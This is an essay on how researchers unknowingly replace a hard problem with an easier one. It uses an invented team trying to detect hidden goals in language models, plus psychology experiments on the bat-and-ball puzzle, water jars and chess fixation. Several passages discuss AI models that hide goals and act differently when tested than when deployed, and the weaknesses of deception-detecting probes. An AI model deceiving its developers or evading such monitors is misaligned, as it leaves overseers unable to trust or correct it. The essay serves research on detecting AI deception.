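# Why researchers do not notice that they have swapped their problem for an easier one

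## What an unnoticed problem substitution is

An unnoticed problem substitution happens when a researcher sets out to solve one problem, solves an easier related one, and still believes the work answers the first. It can happen in any field. A medical team that wants to know whether a drug prolongs life may spend three years showing that it lowers blood pressure. That result is worth having, and the team has gone wrong only if its members have forgotten that they were using blood pressure as a stand-in for survival.

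The problem the researcher set out to solve is the *target problem*, and the easier, related problem that takes its place is the *substitute problem*. A *bridging assumption* is a claim that must be true for a result on the substitute to count as a result on the target. For the drug, the bridging assumption is that patients whose blood pressure falls on it live longer as a result. Blood pressure is a *proxy* here, a measurable stand-in for what the researcher wants to know. A measure's *construct validity* is the degree to which it captures what people say it measures. Psychologists use a similar term, *attribute substitution*, for a much quicker error in which a person who faces a hard question answers an easier one, usually within seconds. A research project lasts months or years and leaves plenty of time for second thoughts, so it is not obvious that attribute substitution explains why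 researchers swap problems without noticing.

Such swaps would be harmful in AI alignment, where researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intended, and to find out whether the systems do. This is difficult partly because a capable system might acquire some other goal and hide it, behaving well in tests and differently once in use. A researcher who wrongly believed she could detect this would give false reassurance about the systems that most need checking. *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* claims that people in the field commonly work around its hard parts.

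### An invented example

In this example, an invented team uses a real method. Four researchers want to know whether a language model, a program trained to produce text, has goals that it hides from its developers. They agree on the question in conversation, and nobody writes it down.

The question is too broad to start on. In the first week someone points out that a model with a hidden goal would presumably have to deceive people about it, so the team agrees to look for deception. Nobody has a collection of verified cases of a model hiding a goal, but the team can easily produce deceptive statements by telling the model to pretend to be a deceptive person and make claims about whales and capital cities. They do this, repeat it with an honest person, and soon have 500 statements labeled deceptive and 500 labeled honest.

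The team then trains a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes a language model's activations (the lists of numbers it computes while processing text) and outputs a label. They train it on 800 statements and test it on the other 200. The first version gets 81% right. They try other layers of the network and correct some labels, and after two months the probe gets 96% right, or 192 of the 200. They write a paper that describes this result as progress on detecting hidden goals.

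The team has found out whether a probe can distinguish statements the model made when told to deceive from statements it made when told to be honest. Nobody proposed studying this instead of hidden goals, and the others would have objected if somebody had. Each change to the question had a good local reason, and it looked small because the team compared the new question with the previous week's. Hiding a goal is close to deceiving, and deceiving is close to making deceptive statements. Once the statements were labelled, the team counted a statement as deceptive if it had that label.

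The invented team's training data are realistic. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trains probes on small sets of true and false factual statements, under prompts to "pretend" to be an honest or a deceptive person. Unlike the invented team, it also tests the probes on ten richer sets of deceptive behaviour. It found that changing the subject and structure of the training facts explained only 2.5% of the variation in how well probes performed. So if the invented team had checked its result by replacing the facts about whales with facts about chemistry, and had seen the same 96%, it would have learned very little about hidden goals.

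The 96% is relevant to the target only if several bridging assumptions hold. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, challenge the assumptions that real detectors rely on. They want to detect *strategic* deception, a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. A statement can look deceptive without meeting that definition. It may be a reflex. A model trained to give wrong answers to any user called Alice is probably not trying to make Alice believe anything. It may be role-play. When a test prompt cast Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro as a Secret Service agent with a security breach to cover up, it answered with stage directions about its ramrod posture and unflinching gaze, much as a novelist would. Or the prompt may have changed what the model believes, as seems to happen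 when a prompt tells Gemini that it is Qwen, another company's model. If Gemini then introduces itself as Qwen, it may simply be mistaken.

Accuracy on held-out statements is no protection, because the held-out statements come from the same source and carry the same ambiguity. There is a neat demonstration in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), which concerns probes fitted only on contexts that call for a truthful answer. In such contexts the true answer and the answer the task prescribes are the same on every single example, so the data cannot settle which of the two the probe has learned to track. In a context that calls for a false answer they come apart, and if there are only two possible answers they are exact opposites. The usual score is the AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect).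 For one and the same probe on the deceptive contexts, it follows from the labels alone that

AUROC as a truth detector + AUROC as a prescribed-answer detector = 1.

A probe that scores 0.9 at tracking the prescribed answer must score 0.1 at tracking the truth, whether or not the activations still contain information about the truth. On one prompt variant, two probes that were both perfect on held-out examples scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same new trials.

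The invented team's labels contain a similar coincidence, because every statement labelled deceptive also followed an instruction to deceive. A detector that picked up only the instruction would also reach 96%.

A probe trained on simple cases could still work on serious ones. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites a 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, whose probes, trained on contrasting honest and deceptive instructions, reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 on strategic deception outside their training data. Smith and colleagues doubt that one of the study's scenarios, in which a trading bot conceals an insider tip from its boss, is clearly more than role-play. They accept that detectors trained on simple cases might generalise to serious ones, but object that nobody can currently test whether they do. The invented team made a different mistake, which was never asking whether its probe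 would generalise. If the probe turned out years later to catch hidden goals, that would be good luck, and the team would still have swapped its problem without noticing.

### Easier problems chosen in the open

Working on easier problems is still a legitimate and widely recommended method. Polya's classic handbook *How to Solve It* advises, "If you cannot solve the proposed problem try to solve first some related problem." A 2025 post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *solve a simpler version of the problem*, presents the same advice as the one tip worth giving.

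In an example from Polya, a student must draw a square inside a triangle, with two corners on the base and one on each of the other sides. The student cannot do it, so the teacher suggests dropping part of the condition. Squares with only three corners on the triangle are easy to draw, and their fourth corners all lie on a straight line. The point where that line meets the remaining side is the corner the student needs. The student never mistakes one of these squares for a solution, because the teacher keeps pointing out that the fourth corner "is not yet there where it should be".

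Here the substitute is what Polya calls an auxiliary problem, one we consider "not for its own sake" but in the hope that it will help with the original. He remarks that we sometimes choose such a problem merely because it is new and we are tired of the old one, and he warns that after enough variations we may lose the original altogether. To guard against this, he suggests asking along the way, "Did you use the whole condition?"

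The alignment researcher Alex Turner defends the method in his field in *Problem relaxation as a tactic*. He recommends weakening the constraints until the problem is still a little confusing but some progress is possible, and he warns against assuming away all of the difficulty. In 2018 he was looking for a way to measure an AI system's impact on the world, so that designers could penalise harmful side effects, and had convinced himself that no clean solution existed. He imagined having unlimited computing power but was still confused. He then imagined that the system had a perfect model of the world and that somebody had written out human preferences in full as a mathematical function. He saw almost at once that harmful impact is a loss of the ability to achieve what people prefer. Since nobody has such a function, he asked what he could do without it, and ended up with a penalty on changes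 in the system's ability to achieve goals in general. He concedes that the method has loopholes.

A commenter on the post describes the skill as moving back and forth between "could we solve problem X if we assume Y?" and "can we assume Y?". Turner did both. Dropping a constraint is also reasonable when it will be easy to meet later. In *Relaxation-Based Search, From Everyday Life To Unfamiliar Territory*, a traveller books a flight home without considering how to reach the airport. Neither reason applied to the classifier team, which dropped the hardest part of its problem, a model with a goal of its own to hide, and never returned to it.

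### Telling the cases apart

A researcher who has swapped problems without noticing would deny that anything had changed. In a *declared simplification*, by contrast, the researcher openly chooses an easier problem and says how it differs from the target. A deliberate change of target is also open, but here the researcher has learned something and gives up the original question, at least for now. Smith and colleagues discuss several such changes. One is to detect whether a model knowingly states a falsehood, whatever its intentions. Another is to pick out concrete bad behaviours in today's models and detect those, which they say would be "a different target" from strategic deception.

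From outside the three can look identical, down to the last decimal. The classifier team could have published its 96% in any of these ways:

| | What the team writes | What it says is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Declared simplification | "We want to detect hidden goals. As a first step we detect deception on instruction." | Evidence that the two look alike inside the model |
| Deliberate change of target | "We set out to detect hidden goals and found that we could not label examples. We now study deception on instruction." | Everything about hidden goals, which the team has stopped claiming to study |
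| Unnoticed swap | "We have made progress on detecting hidden goals." | More data, a larger model, the last 4% |

One test is to ask the author to state the original question without the method's vocabulary, then say what the result leaves unanswered and what would have to be true for it to count toward an answer. An author who has swapped problems without noticing will tend to state the substitute question instead ("can we separate honest from deceptive activations?") and to name gaps that more of the same work would fill.

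Forgetting the original problem for a while is not fatal if the researcher can still get back to it from the solution. Ian Stewart writes in a foreword to Polya's book that mathematicians are often so pleased with a solution that they forget it belongs to "some other problem that they happen to know is equivalent". His example is a puzzle about connecting kitchen appliances to plugs without crossing the cables. A topologist mentally deforms the room until the answer is obvious, but leaves out the step of deforming it back. If pressed, the topologist can supply that step after a few seconds' thought, whereas the classifier team has no step that leads back to its original problem.

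The test has weaknesses. The question can draw an author's attention to the gap, so she may first notice it while answering and sincerely believe that she knew of it all along. A record from the start of the project is better evidence than her memory. An author may also describe the gap correctly in a paragraph on limitations and overlook it again in the abstract. The test detects only sincere errors, so someone engaged in *knowing overclaiming*, stating more than he believes the work has shown, could pass in private and still publish the third version. If the target was vague from the start, there may be no fact about whether anyone swapped it, which is one reason Polya wants students to be able to state a problem fluently before they begin.

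### Five reasons the swap might stay hidden

All five explanations below fit the classifier team, and a single case cannot show which of several causes was responsible. Separating the causes requires studies that vary one and hold the others constant. Psychologists have mostly run such studies on people who do not work on AI, so applying the results requires assuming that they also hold for alignment researchers.

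1. Success feels like progress. Going from 81% to 96% is satisfying, and the satisfaction may be the same whichever question the number answers. Evidence for this would be people reporting a sense of progress that follows their success on the substitute even when they are getting no nearer to the target. If they reported growing unease instead, the explanation would be in trouble.

2. The framing sets early. Once the team saw its problem as one of sorting statements, other ways of seeing it may have stopped occurring to anyone. The right experiment gives some people a workable first approach and others none, and checks whether the first group more often misses a better one. It needs to include experts, since experience might either protect against the effect or make it worse.

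3. The original question is not on paper. With nothing to compare against, each week's question can pass for the first one. Comparisons of research plans with the finished papers can show how often questions change without acknowledgement. They cannot show by themselves that writing helps. For that, researchers who keep the original question in view would have to drift less, or notice it more, than those who do not.

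4. Colleagues share the framing. The people best placed to object were in the room when the question changed, and reviewers who train probes themselves may find nothing odd. If that is what hides the swap, competent outsiders should catch it in papers that insiders passed. If outsiders miss it just as often, the fault lies elsewhere.

5. Researchers defend an agenda that is producing results. The probe has brought the team a paper and perhaps a grant, and to admit the gap would put both at risk. This predicts that people judge the same flawed inference more leniently when it supports their own work, and that the leniency shrinks when they have nothing to lose. Evidence of bias alone would not be enough, because a researcher may see the gap perfectly well and keep quiet about it. There would also have to be signs that the belief was sincere, for instance that people stood by it when accuracy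 paid better than loyalty.

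## Experiments on whether people sense that they answered an easier question

Each of those explanations assumes that a person can answer the wrong question without feeling that anything is wrong. Psychologists have studied this with puzzles that take a few seconds, and they disagree about how far it is true.

Kahneman and Frederick's *Representativeness Revisited* (2002) gives the standard account of attribute substitution. When asked how likely it is that a shy, tidy man is a librarian, for example, people tend to judge how much he resembles one and forget how few librarians there are. Kahneman and Frederick held that people do this "usually without being aware of the substitution". In the article based on his Nobel lecture, Kahneman writes that people monitor their own quick answers, but that this monitoring is "normally lax".

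### The bat-and-ball problem

Most of the experiments use one puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

Most people think of 10 cents. But a bat that costs $1 more than a 10-cent ball costs $1.10, and the pair then comes to $1.20. If the ball costs x cents, the bat costs x + 100, so

x + (x + 100) = 110, which gives x = 5.

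The 10-cent answer solves a different equation:

x + 100 = 110, which gives x = 10.

The common answer to the bat-and-ball problem, 10 cents, would be correct if the bat cost $1. According to the substitution account, readers turn "costs $1 more than the ball" into "costs $1" and then do the sum correctly.

*The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited*, a forum post, cites a meta-analysis of 118 studies in which only 32% of participants solved the bat-and-ball puzzle. The arithmetic is not what makes it hard. In one experiment from *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test*, 101 people solved an average of 1.36 out of three puzzles that had a tempting wrong answer and 2.44 out of three that did not, although the second set had more awkward sums (a cake and a piece of fruit cost $8.47, and the cake costs $6.71).

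### A control version without the swap

People who give the 10-cent answer may suspect that it is wrong, even though they could have checked it with a single addition. Somebody can feel uneasy about an answer, have no idea how to improve it, and hand it in anyway.

De Neys, Rossi and Houdé (2013), in *Bats, balls, and substitution sensitivity*, tested whether people feel uneasy when they have answered an easier question than the one asked. They gave 248 undergraduates two puzzles and asked after each one how sure they were of their answer, from 0 to 100%. One puzzle had the usual bat-and-ball structure. In the other, the control, a magazine and a banana cost $2.90 together, the magazine costs $2, and the student must find the banana's price. Half the students saw the control first.

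Only 21% of the students solved the standard version, compared with 98% for the control. Of the 195 wrong answers to the standard version, 194 were "10 cents", so the students were not guessing at random. Those who gave that answer were less confident in it than in their answer to the control (p < .0001).

The control can show whether people notice the swap because it states outright the easier question they are supposed to be swapping in. Suppose a student reads "costs $1 more" as "costs $1" without noticing. To her, both problems call for the same kind of subtraction, so she should be equally sure of both answers. If she is less sure of her answer to the problem she misread, she must have registered something in the sentence she misread.

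People may overstate their confidence because they don't like to admit that they doubt an answer they gave, so a single confidence rating is weak evidence. The comparison also corrects for this, because overstatement should raise both ratings and leave the difference between them intact.

In *Substitution Sensitivity and the Bat-and-Ball Problem*, Machalani, Gallant and colleagues repeated the experiment with 264 students at McGill University in Montreal. Those who gave the usual wrong answer were again clearly less confident on the puzzle than on the control. However, 50% of the students solved the standard version, far more than in the original experiment. The team suspects that some had met such questions before, perhaps while preparing for graduate admission tests. This does not affect the confidence result, which concerns only the 44% who gave the usual wrong answer. The experiments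 in *Biased but in Doubt* also found lowered confidence on other problems in which an intuitive answer conflicts with the correct one.

Rossi, Cassotti and colleagues (2013), in *Development of Substitution Bias Sensitivity*, gave the puzzles to 115 fifteen-year-olds from a middle school near Paris and compared them with the original 248 adults. The ability to detect one's own errors is still developing at that age, so if the adults' lower confidence came from noticing a mismatch, the adolescents' confidence should drop less. The adolescents solved the standard puzzle about as often as the adults and were about as confident on the control, but those who gave the 10-cent answer were slightly surer of it than the adults were. The test for whether the drop differed between the age groups fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p < .055). The result is consistent with the explanation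 but gives it only weak support.

### What the lowered confidence measures

An obvious objection is that people are more confident about the control because it is an easier problem. Rossi and colleagues reply that anyone who had swapped the problems without noticing would find them equally easy, so a person who feels that the standard version is harder has noticed something.

The reply is sound, but the "something" is still vague. Szollosi, Bago and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the determinants of confidence in the bat-and-ball problem*, found that people's confidence was predicted by whether they had tried to verify their answer and by how difficult they thought the task was. Machalani and colleagues concede that their ratings might reflect a student's view of her own mathematical ability, or the complicated wording, as well as any sense of having gone wrong. A student may feel less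 sure because she finds the phrase "more than" awkward, and have no idea that she has changed the question.

This matters for applying the finding to researchers. The classifier team from the invented example could have felt that detecting hidden goals was difficult and responded by cleaning its labels and trying more layers. Feeling that a problem is hard encourages people to put more effort into the same method, and they would go back to the question only if they felt that it had changed.

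Some people may not sense the swap at all. *Response* (2018) recorded where people looked while they solved two versions of the bat-and-ball puzzle. Both versions said that the bat costs 100 euros more than the ball, but the tempting version gave the total price and the control gave the price of the ball. People who solved the puzzle looked longer at the shared sentence in the tempting version than in the control, while people who got it wrong did not, on average. In the first of the two experiments, between a third and a little under half of those who got it wrong gave the sentence any extra attention, depending on the measure, which is no more than random variation would produce.

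The eye-tracking team takes this to mean that many errors arise before any reasoning starts. These readers never took in "more than", so their answer had nothing to conflict with. Frey, Bago and De Neys (2017) published a commentary on the study, and the team stood by its interpretation in a reply. The two sets of results are closer than they look, because average confidence can drop even if most people have no doubts. If six people in ten were 100% sure of the wrong answer and the other four were 60% sure, the group would average 84%.

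### Doubt that changes nothing

Frederick returned to the puzzle two decades later, publishing 59 new studies with Meyer in 2023. The studies had more than 72,000 participants, and much of the work tested ways to get people to give up the wrong answer of 10 cents.

It was surprisingly difficult to get people to give up the intuitive answer to the bat-and-ball problem, which is 10 cents. *Intuition Can Lead Us Astray, And Isn't Easy To Overcome* describes studies in which Meyer and Frederick warned some people that the problem was trickier than it looked, told others that the intuitive answer was wrong and gave them a second try, and asked others to consider whether the answer could be 5. Each approach helped somewhat, but most people still did not reach the right answer. Even when the researchers gave the answer as 5 and asked people to write a 5 in the blank, 18% answered 10. Some of that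 18% had presumably stopped reading, so the figure probably overstates how stubborn people are. Nick Byrd reports another result in *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later* that inattention explains less convincingly. Nearly half of the online participants stuck with 10 cents after the researchers had told them it was incorrect.

Meyer and Frederick also showed people simple arithmetic that contradicts the intuitive answer. Many kept that answer anyway, especially when it was approximately right. The evidence against it was in front of them, so they did not need to sense that anything was wrong.

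They sort people into four groups. The reflective solve the puzzle at once. The careless get it wrong but can solve it once they know that 10 is not the answer. The hopeless cannot or will not solve it, and the stubborn still insist on 10. Kahneman and Frederick's original account, in which a lazy check lets an error through, fits the careless well but not the stubborn, who reject the result even when the check is done for them.

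One finding, that most people who answered 10 said they were 100% sure, seems to conflict with De Neys and colleagues. But the earlier study measured a difference between two averages, and a minority who doubted their answer could produce that difference. Raoelison and De Neys (2019) acknowledge in *Do we de-bias ourselves?* that not everyone who gets the puzzle wrong shows signs of doubt. So it is too strong to say, as a general rule, either that people are unaware of the substitution or that they sense their error. Faint doubt is common, but people seldom act on it.

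Byrd notes another point in the 2023 paper that bears more directly on research. People often know quite well how they got to 10 cents, and most seem to have subtracted $1.00 from $1.10. They could describe every step, but they do not see that those steps answer a different question from the one asked. Similarly, the classifier team could give a faultless account of how they built their probe, but this would not help them see that they had switched to an easier question.

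Sometimes the easier method gives the right answer. Meyer and Frederick asked people to complete the sentence "1 in ___ people smoke", given that 1 in 10 men and 1 in 30 women do. Only 7% gave the correct answer, 15. When they wrote the men's rate as the equivalent 3 in 30, 49% did. People tend to average the numbers they are given. In the first version, averaging 10 and 30 gives 20. In the second, averaging 3 and 1 gives 2 in 30, which is 1 in 15. A person who solved only the second version would have no reason to suspect the method.

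### Whether the doubt grows with time

People have months to develop doubts during a research project, much longer than they have with a puzzle. The closest experiment to a test of whether doubt grows over time lasted an hour. Raoelison and De Neys gave 62 people 50 versions of the bat-and-ball problem, with different objects and quantities, mixed with 50 control problems. For each problem, people gave a hunch within five seconds while holding a pattern of crosses in memory, then took as long as they liked to give a final answer. Nobody told them whether they were right.

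Thirty-eight of the 62 people were wrong almost throughout. Fourteen were right from the first puzzle, and only 10 started out wrong and then recognized the error. All 10 recognized it before the twentieth puzzle, usually after a single trial in which they corrected their own hunch. Performance on the controls stayed near perfect, so the people who stayed wrong were not merely bored.

The researchers also had a rough measure of unease, which was how much longer people took to give a wrong answer than to answer a control problem correctly. For final answers, the extra time fell from 689 milliseconds on the first trial to 358 on the last. For hunches, it fell from 316 milliseconds to roughly zero. Times varied enormously from person to person, and the researchers call this only a descriptive trend. If the trend is real, people become more comfortable with the swap as they repeat it. The invented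 team spent two months improving its probe, which gave it plenty of time to become comfortable in this way.

### How far this carries over to research

Anyone can check an answer to the puzzle by adding two numbers, but there is no such check for whether a probe has found a hidden goal. People mostly skip the check on the puzzle, so there is little reason to expect people without one to do better, though the experiments cannot show how much worse they do.

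The students could also see the question as they answered, so whatever faint doubt they had could have come from reading the words "more than". The classifier team never wrote its question down. A doubt that depends on a mismatch between question and answer is less likely to arise when people have only their memory of the question, and by then they may be remembering the substitute. None of these studies varied whether people could still see the problem when they judged their answer, which would have been a more useful experiment here.

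Higher stakes could make researchers either more or less likely than the students to notice a substitution. Machalani and colleagues attribute to Kahneman and Frederick the view that people are especially likely to trust a quick judgment when they are not deeply committed. A researcher who has spent two years on a problem is committed, so she may check more carefully, but she also has more to lose if the check fails. The students had spent only a few seconds on the ball problem, perhaps for course credit, and lost nothing if they got it wrong.

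The participants were mostly undergraduates, schoolchildren and people recruited online, and none of the experiments specifically studied scientists working in their own field. Expertise might make it easier for scientists to notice that they have changed the question, but it might equally bring a familiar method to mind so quickly that they consider no other reading of the question.

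## Experiments on how a first framing blocks better ones

A first workable idea can keep people from finding a better one, even after only a few minutes of practice with it. Psychologists call this the *Einstellung effect*, from a German word for attitude or mental set. The experiments are relevant to the classifier team because, once it had a version of its problem that worked, it looked for improvements only within that version.

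### Luchins's water jars

The American psychologist Abraham Luchins published the classic experiments in 1942. He asked people to imagine three empty jars and to measure out an exact amount of water by filling the jars and pouring from one into another. In one problem the jars held 21, 127 and 3 units, and the target was 100. The solution is to fill the second jar, pour off enough to fill the first, and then fill the third twice:

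127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100.

Luchins gave people several jar problems that could all be solved by the same rule, B − A − 2C, where A, B and C are the jar sizes. He then gave them jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and asked for 20. The rule still works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), but so does the simpler A − C (23 − 3). Next he gave them jars of 28, 76 and 3 and asked for 25. The rule gives 42 here, so the solver needs A − C.

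According to the summary in *Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008), over 80% of participants kept using the long method when both methods worked. When the long method failed, 64% did not solve the problem, compared with 5% of a control group who had skipped the practice problems.

Keeping the long method was harmless because it gave the right amount of water and saved people from thinking again. The 64% who failed the last problem are more worrying. Nearly all of them could presumably have solved it if they had not done the earlier ones first, yet many declared it insoluble. They had good evidence that their rule would not produce 25, and they took this as evidence that no method would.

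Luchins's blunt warning, "Don't be blind," helped somewhat. More than half of the participants who heard it found a short method, according to Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022). But most attempts to prevent or weaken the effect were ineffective, according to a passage that Psychology Software Tools reproduces, apparently from a later paper by Luchins. Solvers who look for another method have trouble abandoning the old one. *Using position rather than color at the traffic light* cites recordings of people thinking aloud while working on the jar problems, in which they kept starting with the wrong jar even as they searched for an alternative.

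### Chess players and the shorter win

Luchins's participants had learned their rule minutes earlier, so they were hardly experts in it. Chess allows a better test of experts, because ratings measure players' skill precisely and strong players know many standard patterns. One of these is the smothered mate, in which a player gives up the queen to lure an enemy piece onto the enemy king's only escape square.

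In a 1990 study that Bilalić and colleagues describe, Pertti Saariluoma gave 12 chess players four smothered-mate problems, then a position where the same pattern worked but two quicker wins were also available. Ten of the 12 missed both. He then had half of the players practise one of the quicker wins and half practise the other. When the position came up again, each group found the win it had practised and still missed the other.

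Bilalić and colleagues left out the practice problems because every good chess player already knows the smothered mate. They showed 34 strong players a position that could be won in five moves with a smothered mate or in three with a less familiar sequence. They asked for the shortest win, set no time limit, and had the players think aloud. Players who missed the three-move win then saw the same position with one bishop moved, so that the smothered mate no longer worked. A separate group of 24 weaker players saw only this second position.

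| Players | Standard deviations above the average rating | Found the three-move win with the smothered mate available | Found it with the smothered mate removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters (6) | 5.5 | 100% | not needed |
| International Masters (6) | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters (11) | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters (11) | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A (8) | 2 | not tested | 63% |
| Class B (8) | 1 | not tested | 13% |
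| Class C (8) | 0 | not tested | 0% |

Every player who missed the quicker win found it once the familiar one was gone, so they did not lack the knowledge to find it. When the familiar win, a smothered mate, was available, Masters did about as well as Class B players did without it. Across the levels tested, its presence lowered players' performance by roughly three standard deviations of skill, and a player that much weaker than an opponent has almost no chance of winning a game.

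Laziness was not why players missed the shorter win, because every player saw the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter. Those who found the three-move win typically took 7 to 10 seconds, and those who failed searched for 8 or 9 seconds before giving up. Nobody searched for long, though. The players had as much time as they wanted, but they already had a win and no sign that it was second best.

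Bilalić and colleagues also showed both wins to 12 other strong players and asked them what percentage of players at each level would find the shorter one. Their guesses were 86% of International Masters, 74% of Masters and 59% of Candidate Masters, far above the true figures. One said that "No Master would miss" it. People who have seen the better answer tend to underestimate how hard it was to find, so readers who spot a flaw in a paper should be slower to conclude that its authors must have known about it.

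The team ran a second experiment with five new positions and the more natural instruction to find the best move. On the four harder positions, the success rates were 92% for International Masters and Grandmasters combined, 69% for Masters and 35% for Candidate Masters. All the players succeeded on the easy one. So a familiar idea blocks only the better ideas that are hard enough for the player to find.

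### What the players said and where they looked

The spoken reports showed that players believed they were searching for alternatives. To find out whether they were, the same researchers tracked the eye movements of two new groups of Candidate Masters. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet) reviews the results. One group saw the position with both wins, and none of them found the shorter one. They said they had looked for it after spotting the smothered mate, but their eyes had stayed mostly on the squares the smothered mate uses. The other group, who saw the position without the smothered mate, looked at relevant and irrelevant squares about equally at first, then settled on the relevant ones shortly before announcing the answer.

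In *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*, Bilalić and McLeod (2014) report that five players faced the two-win position. The players were shocked when the researchers told them afterwards that the quick win had been there all along. One said, "I would have noticed such a simple solution," and insisted that it must have been a different problem.

The researchers propose that a familiar feature of the problem calls up stored knowledge about how to deal with it, and that this knowledge directs attention to the features it covers. Because those features fit the solver's first idea, the solver becomes more confident in it and misses whatever does not fit or considers it unimportant. The solver does not notice this bias and believes that the search is open-minded.

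Five players and one position are weak evidence, and a player can stare at one corner of the board while thinking about another. *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2013) addressed some of these problems with a larger study. It tracked the eye movements of 17 experts and 17 novices, all active club players, on four test positions mixed with eight others that disguised the purpose. Each test position seemed to offer a familiar checkmate in one corner, but a defending piece prevented it. The best move was elsewhere on the board, so it was easy to tell which of the two moves a player was looking at.

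In one position the familiar move was good but not the best. Eight of the 17 experts and eight of the 17 novices played it, and they kept looking at the corner throughout. The nine experts who played a better move gradually looked away. In the other three positions the familiar move was a blunder. No expert played it, most novices avoided it, and both groups gradually looked away from the corner. Sheridan and Reingold suggest that players keep searching when they see that the familiar move is a blunder, but have no reason to when it is decent.

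They also found a problem with the earlier measure, total looking time. Some experts who had chosen the best move kept looking back at the corner, and their comments suggest they were working out how that move would affect the pieces there. Judged by total looking time, these experts would seem fixated. Counting separate visits distinguishes them from players who were stuck, who made fewer and longer visits.

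### Whether expertise protects

Greater skill clearly helps chess players find a shorter win than the familiar one. In the first of Bilalić and colleagues' experiments, a drop of 100 rating points cut the odds of finding it by a factor of 3.67. Sheridan and Reingold found that experts and novices fell for the familiar move equally often, which seems to contradict this, but their finding is based on one position. Their experts also had an average rating of 2223, close to the Masters and Candidate Masters whom the earlier study had found vulnerable.

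Even very strong players can reject a good plan because of a sound objection that no longer applies. In a third experiment, Bilalić and colleagues showed three positions to 12 specialists in a particular line of play. In the first, a standard plan worked. In the second, one bishop stood on a different square and the plan was bad, as all 12 recognised. In the third, the bishop was still on the unfavourable square, but a knight had also moved and the plan was good again. Four of the five Grandmasters found it. None of the other seven players did, though most of them mentioned the plan before dismissing it. A researcher who gave up on a direct approach to the target problem years ago, for good reasons, could make the same mistake.

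Bilalić and colleagues attribute the Grandmasters' success to having seen the rarer winning pattern often enough that it comes to mind in the few seconds they spend double-checking. If that is right, expertise protects researchers best when they have already learned the better formulation. On an open problem, such as detecting hidden goals, there may be no such formulation to remember.

### Design fixation

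Engineering design is closer to research than chess is, because a design brief has many acceptable answers and no known best one. Designers who see an example solution along with the brief tend to reproduce its features without being asked to. This is called *design fixation*, and *Systematic review of the design fixation phenomenon at the K-12 engineering education* names a 1991 study by Jansson and Smith as the seminal work on it. Early attempts to repeat the result had mixed success, and familiarity with existing products seemed to explain some of what looked like fixation. *Using fMRI to deepen our understanding of design fixation* (2022) found a statistically significant fixation effect in engineering designers.

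In these experiments, how fixated a designer appears depends partly on who scores the designs, which is a weakness of this literature. Neroni, Vasconcelos and Crilly point out in *Studying design fixation with a computer-based task* that researchers usually set open-ended problems and judge the resulting designs by subjective measures.

The broadest evidence also makes fixation look less harmful than its name suggests. *Fixation or inspiration?* (Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2015) combined 43 design studies. People who saw examples produced ideas that were closer to those examples and fell into fewer categories. But their ideas were also more novel, and people who copied more tended to produce better ideas. The benefits were larger when people saw few examples and the examples were unusual. Sio and colleagues think a single uncommon example leads people to search one remote area of ideas deeply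 instead of moving between several.

This is a reason not to treat every narrowing as a mistake. The classifier team might well do better work on detecting instructed deception because it concentrated on that problem. The design studies do not test whether concentrating leads a team to answer the wrong question, because the brief stayed the same throughout.

### The same mechanism in a research project

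Suppose the classifier team, with its probe at 81%, had stopped to ask whether it was missing something. It would probably have checked the labels and the layers of the network, and each check would have either passed or turned up something to fix. The team could have come away more confident without ever considering whether sorted statements have anything to do with hidden goals.

The probe's 81% accuracy would have made it harder for the team to drop their first framing, just as chess players kept their attention on a good but second-best move but looked elsewhere after considering a blunder. An accuracy of 50%, no better than guessing, might have led the team to look for a better framing.

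The chess results also give reason to doubt researchers' assurances, even sincere ones, that they looked for other approaches and found nothing better. The players who missed the three-move win said the same and probably believed it, but the camera showed that their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the familiar solution. A list of the alternatives that a team considered, with the reason for rejecting each, would be more informative.

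In the chess experiments, the dependable way to get players to find the better solution was to remove the familiar one. Even then, players who had first seen the smothered mate took 78 seconds to find the three-move win, while comparable players who had never seen it in that position took 37. The research equivalent would be to ask what the team would do if it could not train a probe.

### A fixed method is not a changed problem

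In all of these tasks the experimenter sets the problem, and it stays the same. A Candidate Master who settles for the smothered mate still knows she was supposed to find the shortest win, and she can see her mistake as soon as someone shows her the three-move sequence. The classifier team never wrote its question down, and lost track of it. The chess experiments show how people can overlook a better answer to a question they still remember, but explaining how they replace the question without noticing takes a further step.

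Some evidence comes close to showing that people swap one question for another without noticing. Luchins's participants who called the last jar problem impossible had arguably answered "can my rule do this?" instead of "can it be done?". They seem to have been sincere, but nobody asked them afterwards which question they thought they had answered. In a more realistic parallel, expert radiologists who find one abnormality on an X-ray sometimes miss others on the same image. One could describe this as a slide from "what is wrong here?" to "is anything wrong here?", but Sheridan and Reingold, who raise the case, caution that the cause is still in dispute.

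Other studies test whether experts can give up their usual way of representing a problem. Bilalić and colleagues describe one in which waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the angle of the water surface in a tilted container. The proposed reason was that they could not stop seeing the task as carrying drinks without spilling. A better-controlled replication found the opposite, that people with more experience of handling liquids did better. In another study, bridge players played the game with altered rules. The experts still beat the novices, but changes to the game's deep structure hurt the experts' play more than the novices'. Bilalić and colleagues object that a bridge expert is not an expert in a different game, so the study does not test expertise. The study is useful here for that same reason, since a researcher who applies a familiar method to a new problem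 is in the same position as those bridge experts.

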